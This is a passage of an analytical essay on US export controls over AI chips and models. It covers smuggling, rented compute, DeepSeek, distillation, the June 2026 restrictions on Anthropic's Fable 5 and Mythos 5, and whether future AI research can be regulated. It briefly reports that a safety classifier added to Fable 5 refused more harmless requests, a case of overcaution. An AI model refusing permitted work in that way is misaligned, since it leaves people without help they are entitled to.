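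IFP expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. On those figures, renting would have supplied more than 40% of the growth in Chinese compute in 2027. Estimates of rented compute are more uncertain than estimates of smuggling. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper limit was roughly all the American cloud capacity that US laboratories were not using. Cloud companies may know how much Chinese customers rent, but they do not publish it.

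The gap seems to have been partly deliberate. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that BIS could already have put remote-access conditions on its chip licenses. It suggested that officials might have held back because renting lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps them as customers of American cloud companies, and gives Washington something it can take away later. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS began mapping the rentals in August, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong model called Kimi K3.

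The November rule on rented compute affected the market before its February deadline. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia told suppliers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Emirati developer DAMAC, which supplies Nvidia computing to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% in less than a month, to $7.19. Other things affect that price too, but one would expect it to fall if Chinese customers were leaving.

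The controls leave a large gap inside the United States. Selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if its parent company is Chinese, so BIS has little power over how the company uses them. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Enforcement

In 2025, BIS had eight export control officers abroad, whose duties include checking that goods are where the buyer said they would be. 정 reports that BIS planned to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later, if Congress approves the money. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or 35,000 per officer. Better chip tracking would make each visit more useful but would not remove the need for visits.

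BIS has too few officers, but its officials also chose not to act. BIS never enforced its worldwide licensing framework of January 2025, and it delayed acting against Megaspeed. According to reports summarized by Rhodium Group, a research firm, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and the listing stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. BIS acted only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job in a scandal over Megaspeed. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favors strict controls, calls the wider pattern "enforcement drift".

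The Megaspeed case bears on the argument that governments can control things that exist and have owners. Megaspeed's chips were physical objects with serial numbers, and Nvidia had looked for them. Even so, the law had little effect while the agency responsible for it had too few inspectors and was under pressure from the seller.

### Chinese substitutes

Inspectors cannot stop Chinese factories from making chips, so the United States and its allies can only make it harder by withholding equipment and parts. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, pays 40–50% more than TSMC to make comparable 5-nanometer-class chips, and that the share of its chips that work is only about a third of TSMC's. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, further limits Huawei's output, according to Epoch AI research cited by ServerNews.

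Beijing is spending heavily to change this. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a network of data centers that would use 80% domestic chips by 2028. The plan may require more chips than Chinese factories can produce. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to the first quarter of 2027.

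China has so far replaced less American technology than the sales figures suggest. According to 정, IFP estimates that about 24% of Chinese AI compute comes from rented foreign chips and 22% from smuggled ones. Nearly half of the total therefore depends on routes that the United States could in principle close.

### What strict enforcement would change

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates what would happen if it did. The paper compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, which gives a smaller gap than IFP's figure for training compute.

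Under the strict policy, the United States enforces its rule on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales to China. The gap doubles from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Under what Rhodium calls a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms keep renting American compute but directs them to the big American cloud companies. The gap then peaks at 7 times in 2027 and shrinks. By 2030 the result also depends on how fast China expands its own chip production:

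| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027 the gap depends almost entirely on US policy, because China cannot build many new chip factories in a year. By 2030, Chinese production matters about as much. Strict enforcement then widens the gap from 5 to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from 3 to 5 if it grows fast.

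Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of these policies, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree with each other. It argues that under either policy, the government would first have to close the smuggling routes and regulate the renting of compute. Otherwise Chinese companies have little reason to accept American conditions, since they can get compute without them.

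The H200 licenses are a large part of the difference. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calculates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that sales up to the legal limit would raise China's total processing power in 2026 by more than 250% over what it would otherwise be. Actual sales may be much smaller. In August, TrendForce described H200 shipments into China as "highly uncertain", and Beijing had already restricted imports of the weaker H20 after Washington allowed its export again.

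### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators said the controls had failed, but the details support a more complicated conclusion.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the 2022 controls. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit just inside those controls. By DeepSeek's account, the final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Even so, the run was far more economical than Meta's training of its largest Llama 3.1 model a few months earlier, which took 30.8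 million chip-hours on H100s.

Most of the saving came from a few engineering choices. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only the 37 billion most relevant to each piece of text. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It also compressed the data the model stores about text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to answer questions.

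Other methods worked around the H800's slowed connections to other chips, the one feature that the rule had restricted. DeepSeek's engineers sent each piece of text to at most four servers, set aside part of every chip to manage communication, and timed the transfers to happen during calculations.

The DeepSeek case is good evidence that scarcity can encourage efficient engineering, but weaker evidence that chip controls are useless, because Nvidia could legally sell the main chips DeepSeek used to China until October 2023. If a Chinese company wanted to rent the same cluster abroad today, the cluster would be almost three times the limit in the new rule on remote access.

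Liang still thought chips mattered. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In the same interview, he estimated that Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. V3 later narrowed that gap. But in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek still attributed the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with the leading closed models, to less training compute.

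DeepSeek has since turned to domestic hardware, with mixed results. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. It is now building data centers with large numbers of Huawei chips, according to China Money Network. The News International reported in late November 2026 that DeepSeek's next flagship model had stalled (*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*). DeepSeek's methods remain influential, but efficiency alone has not let it keep releasing frontier models steadily.

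### Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, relied more on foreign compute. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, probably for training, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called this a breach of US export rules. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

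Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times in November 2026 that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but one of the newspaper's sources said the new restrictions could delay it into 2027.

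These reports are the most direct evidence so far that cutting off compute slows the development of Chinese models. But they are hard to interpret, because the same source attributed part of Z.AI's existing delay to American companies' better defenses against distillation. Z.AI has also partly worked around the shortage. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times as large.

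### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and analysts at Chatham House in London are among the critics who argue that the controls delay rivals but encourage them to build substitutes. In a strong version of this view, The Cipher Brief argues that Washington has gained time, but that Chinese companies are learning to make progress with less hardware and an industry independent of the West is growing. Huang argues that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. His company, Nvidia, would profit from the sales, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because engineers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips have a real reason to keep buying them.

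Supporters reply that scarce compute is still holding Chinese companies back. According to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named access to chips as a major constraint. The Asia Society sees Chinese companies' turn to weaker chips and to renting chips abroad as evidence that the controls are working as intended. IFP argues that sales would not keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing will probably keep requiring its companies to buy domestic ones whatever Washington does. American chips would then add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese chips.

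Since the United States relaxed its rules, Beijing has restricted the H20 and left H200 imports uncertain, and by June 2026 it was drafting its $295 billion plan. If the controls were the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips, loosening them should have weakened that drive, so this evidence favors IFP's account of what would happen now. Critics can still say that the original controls convinced Beijing it could never rely on American suppliers, and that later concessions could not change that. China was already subsidizing its chip industry before 2022, so a fair test would have to measure how much the controls added.

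Rhodium's scenarios suggest that even if the critics are entirely right, and strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production grow fast instead of slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold with or without it. Strict enforcement would also have given a much larger lead in the meantime. The result is still worrying for supporters, because by 2030 China would have a chip industry that the controls couldn't restrict, and that industry would keep growing.

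The next two years should provide better evidence. If Huawei's output rises well above 4% of Nvidia's, with good yields and enough memory, the critics' case will look much stronger. If it falls toward the 2% that CFR projected for 2027, the substitutes are not keeping up with Nvidia, however many chips China makes. For models, comparing Chinese laboratories with each other may be most useful. If compute is what limits them, a company that depended on rented Nvidia chips should slow down more after February 2027 than one that trains on domestic hardware. If both slow down equally, the crackdown on distillation is the likelier cause.

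## What happens when export controls are applied to a model

Chip controls limit what a rival can train, but they don't restrict access to a model that already exists. The US government has also tried to control finished models. In January 2025 it issued a rule on exporting the weights of the largest closed models but never enforced it. In June 2026 it restricted who could use two models over the internet, then withdrew the restriction after eighteen days.

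### How a model differs from a chip

The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. They fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer them in about nine minutes. Making another rack of Blackwell chips takes months of factory work, but copying V3 takes only a little electricity. Copying is also harder to detect than missing hardware. Nvidia could count Megaspeed's processors and find that some were missing, but a company can't discover copied weights this way because it still has the originals.

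Customs records don't help detect exports of model weights either. Analysts noticed the suspicious server shipments from Malaysia because each unit cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A file of weights crosses the border as ordinary encrypted traffic, with no declared value.

Most customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They send a prompt to the developer's server and get an answer back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can log each request, close an account or turn the model off for everybody. Nvidia has no such control over a chip it has sold. A developer that publishes its weights permanently loses this control, because it can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

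| | Advanced chip | Closed weights | Access through the developer's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Thousands of dollars and scarce factory time | Almost nothing, for anyone who gets in | No copy changes hands | Almost nothing, for anyone |
| What crosses the border | A heavy object with a serial number | A file | Prompts and answers | A file, any number of times |
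| Who has possession | The buyer | The developer | The developer | Everyone who downloads it |
| Can anyone undo the release? | Sometimes, by finding and seizing the chip | Not after a theft | Yes, within hours | No |

### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS's January 2025 framework added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That is roughly what 14,300 B200s could do in 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. As with TPP, officials needed only a number to tell whether a closed model was covered. Sending covered weights to any other country required a license. Companies based in the United States or a listed ally could use an exception if they stored the weights securely, while companies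 based elsewhere faced a presumption of denial.

The rule excluded open weights, in line with BIS's older policy of not controlling published software and technology. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, presumably because a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. Control of any given model would therefore have been temporary. If officials had judged power by performance, and Chinese open-weight models had stayed about half a year behind, an American model would have been exempt after about half a year.

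The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also applied US law to model weights from foreign data centers that used controlled chips, even after another developer had fine-tuned or compressed them. The bureau warned American cloud companies that if they helped a customer from outside the allied group train such a model, the weights might well leave the country "due to their digital nature". The companies had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

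BIS deliberately did not restrict access to models. Its guidelines for approved foreign data centers permitted API access and did not stop companies from publishing their weights. The guidelines mainly aimed to prevent theft. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model that fills a trillion bytes, a connection reaches that threshold at about 63 kilobytes per second.

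Two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would drop it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO, the audit office of Congress, later found that the instruction not to enforce the framework counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review agency rules. No company had needed a license under 4E091 by the time BIS repealed the framework in November 2026, so nobody knows how well the control would have worked.

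### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Within days, officials learned of a report that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

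At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter formally imposed a license requirement, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no license. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. The company therefore turned off both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter allowed to use them.

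A chip exporter can check a buyer's address and parent company before shipping. Anthropic would have had to run similar checks on what it called "hundreds of millions of people" between prompts. Its business customers had the same problem on a smaller scale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned them in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that internal tools might be automatically sending requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff.

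Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that other public models could do what the report described, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked for the evidence and the criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

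Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense for an export control, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users and Fable 5 was open to the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for releasing the models.

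On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He said BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic says it added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked more cybersecurity tasks but also refused more harmless ones. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of misuse, and staff and compute for joint testing. No regulation extended these commitments to Anthropic's competitors.

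The episode still affected other companies. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited the release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the June 12 letter, and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

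### Is answering a prompt an export?

The June 12 letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a section of the export regulations that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) names China and Russia among the countries that worried Lutnick.

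Private letters of this kind are common, and BIS had used one for the H20 chip in 2025. Brian Egan wrote in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that the tool was familiar but this order's breadth was unprecedented. The intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation.

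Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify one. The letter also treated use over a network as an export, contrary to BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing and another from 2011. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS this power, and this suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

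For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California, for example, counts as an export to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that answering a prompt does not release controlled technology, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival with enough answers can reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. The essay concludes that the mere possibility of distillation should not make answering a prompt a deemed export either.

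It also discusses a narrower theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, under which a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would fit an order against particular outputs much better than one against two whole models.

BIS was more cautious in its November 2026 rule on rented chips. If its lawyers had been confident in the June theory, they could have called the rental itself an export.

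On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington to overturn the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to ask for an injunction. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers and that a model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade sanctions. It dropped the case after access returned, and no judge ruled on whether BIS had the power it used. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

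### How foreign buyers and developers reacted

The day after the shutdown, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and advertised its "borderless access". Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three announcements as responses to the order, but only the timing and marketing could have been, because a competitive model can't be trained that quickly.

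Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order led foreign governments and companies to see dependence on American AI as a risk. They note that Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2% of traffic on the routing platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so it is better evidence that alternatives were available than that the order caused anyone to switch. Their availability still matters, because a customer who distrusts American policy has few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips but can download a model that is perhaps half a year behind and keep it whatever Washington does.

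The warning that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most engineers at leading American laboratories is too strong. It is based on estimates that up to 70% of the laboratories' technical employees are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are now US citizens or permanent residents, and the export regulations do not count them as foreign. The ban could still badly disrupt research while affecting far fewer than half of the engineers.

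### Encryption in the 1990s

Casado's claim that attempts to "regulate math" always fail draws on the history of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a license from the State Department. Companies sold weaker versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a 40-bit key by trying possible values on idle computers.

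Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. A district judge held that source code was speech. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. He explained in the order that the government controlled such software for what it did, not for the information it contained. Bernstein continued the case against the new rules.

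In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one for the plaintiff in *Bernstein v. United States*. It found that the licensing system for encryption exports was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before speaking. The system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for proper court review. The judges stressed that they were not treating all software as speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it never became binding precedent. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed the rules. From January 2000, companies could sell consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

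Besides lawsuits, the export controls faced commercial pressure, because online shopping needed strong encryption and foreign companies were willing to supply it. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. The rules were also easy to get around. MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which anyone could legally export. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed edition of a newer version to rebuild the program.

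This history supports Casado's argument about methods that are short, public and require little computing power, and it suggests that any license on published weights would work poorly. Controls on software can still have effects, though. For most of the decade, foreign users of American browsers got weaker security. The damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit.

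Frontier models differ from Snuffle in important ways. They take thousands of chips to train, and the companies that keep them closed want to prevent copying as much as the government does. They are also too large to export as a book, since V3's weights would fill about 134 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

### Are model weights speech?

If the government required a license to publish weights, a developer could repeat Bernstein's argument. Its success would depend partly on whether weights resemble source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they don't. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and people learn little by reading them.

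Lawfare, which published that argument, has also published the opposite one, that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are built from expression and produce it. If so, a law restricting them would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It argues that a chatbot's opinions are not well understood as messages from one human to another, but accepts that some laws on AI systems could still be unconstitutional.

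A licensing requirement can be unconstitutional even if model weights are not speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They would still consider restrictions on open release or API access a prior restraint, and government classification of AI research a "classic" one. A ban on publishing a training method would therefore be harder to defend in court than a ban on exporting the trained weights, which matters for the claim that officials cannot regulate future advances.

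*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Bernstein panel's objections suggest that these would be clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. The June 12 letter had none of them. They would somewhat limit the government's freedom to act, and in an emergency officials would probably want to act before a court had heard the case.

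### Distillation

A rival can distill a closed model without getting its weights. The rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked reasoning, the rival's model also learns how to approach a problem.

In 2025, DeepSeek compared training a small model on a stronger model's outputs with training it by trial and error. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them derived from its own R1 line of models. The result solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. Training a Qwen model of the same size by large-scale trial and error, without those examples, cost more, and that model solved 47%.

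Developers can also distill competitors' models by training on their answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so such accounts are hard to catch individually. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on this scale cannot replace a company's own training, but it can teach an already capable model skills that would otherwise take many expensive experiments to develop.

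A competitor made the accusation, and the accused companies' progress has other causes too. Better evidence may come from what happens when distillation gets harder. Z.AI's delays may be an example, though the chip restrictions were tightening at the same time.

The 2025 rule on weights would not have stopped any of this, because no weights were transferred. An access rule like the June letter could, but only if the developer can tell fraudulent accounts from real ones, which it has reason to do even without a license requirement. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the US government responded to Moonshot's Kimi with trade and sanctions tools, although by the government's own account the misconduct was fraudulent API access and chip smuggling. By this reasoning, the government should punish the fraud and leave open weights alone.

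Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, worries about open weights for a different reason. Truth on the Market reports that he calls them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would gain if others agreed with him, but distillation makes his worry more plausible. A company that spends billions on a model will earn less from it if a rival can distill some of the model's abilities and give them away. Once the rival has published its weights, neither the company nor the government can take them back.

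## Why advances that have not been made are hard to regulate

Officials at least knew which models they meant when they restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Regulating the next advance is harder because they don't know what it will be, may not be able to detect work on it, and can't easily keep it from spreading once one laboratory has it. Some of these obstacles are much easier to get around than others, though people who say that governments cannot regulate innovation often mean all three.

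### Describing an unknown invention

The first obstacle is the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people know too little about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the harms usually appear only after products based on the technology are in wide use.

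*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the effects of air pollution or leaded gasoline. Today the harms are obvious, but changing the car means changing many other things that depend on it.

Collingridge thought people could still have some control over technology if they made decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He also suggested keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones, because a society that depends on one expensive system can't easily abandon it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that the many authors who cite the dilemma rarely engage with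 the rest of his argument.

Croy objects that this advice requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said people lack. Keeping a decision reversible costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the first cars, since people had decades of experience with something similar.

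The next frontier model is more like the electric car. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. It then checks a forecast made by extending the trend from September 2024, just as the first reasoning models were arriving. These models work through a problem before answering, which was a major change in method, yet the forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. Someone who knew nothing about the invention could therefore have predicted roughly how capable models would become.

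Officials can't tell from a single score which new dangers to expect. Ho and colleagues also estimate that progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, so a longer forecast from the old trend would have been less accurate. Still, such a forecast gives officials far more information than anyone had about cars in 1908.

Lawmakers can also write a rule based on what a system can do, without mentioning how it works. Gupta and Reddie propose this for AI weapons in *The LLM Mirage* (2026). Under their definition, a system that can design new pathogens counts as a weapon, regardless of what its developer intended or how little compute they used. They argue that compute is a poor guide to danger, and point out that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters on chips about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200.

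This solves much of the drafting problem that Casado and his colleagues raised, because engineers can't escape such a rule by inventing a different kind of system. But broad definitions can cover too much. Gupta and Reddie's definition also includes "psychological harm" and anything that creates an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", which might include a good logistics program. They would make it more precise with tests that experts keep updating.

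Capability rules are limited mainly because inspectors can only test systems that exist. Such a rule can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model and specify in advance what researchers must not build, but it doesn't identify which experiment will lead to such a model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that testing the most dangerous models after training is too late, because no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

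So lawmakers can mostly get around the first obstacle for dangers they can already name, such as help with biological weapons, but they can't write a specific rule against a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Seeing the research

A frontier training run fills a data center, but the research behind it may take less compute. An earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), examined how much compute researchers had used to invent the methods in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI.

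Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in the main stage of training, including those carried over from three earlier models. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper and calculated the total compute used to train all of its models. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat all the Transformer experiments in about 28 hours.

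Barnett also estimated how fast the hardware had to be, because some innovations need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Several of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check that they worked.

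Barnett then considered how a government cap on research compute would have affected these innovations. If each project had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100 chips gives about the same result. Barnett concluded that caps alone "are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and that US chip controls probably won't slow this kind of research in rival countries either.

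The study probably understates how much compute research takes. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and other teams often do the large-scale tests later. The study also omits the secret methods of companies like OpenAI and everything developers do after the main stage of training. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economize, so some could have managed with less.

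Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number used also grew about 2.5 times a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, or roughly a month's work for those chips. Inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing work on that scale. But part of the growth may have occurred simply because researchers now have larger machines to use.

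Some people who train frontier models say small experiments are a poor guide to large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. If that is typical, a laboratory without a large cluster can have plenty of ideas but can't tell which ones work at large scale.

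Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means researchers can largely make up for missing compute, while 0 means extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

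Counting raw compute gave an estimate of 2.58, while counting the near-frontier experiments a company could afford gave about 0. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as models grew.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends heavily on it. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

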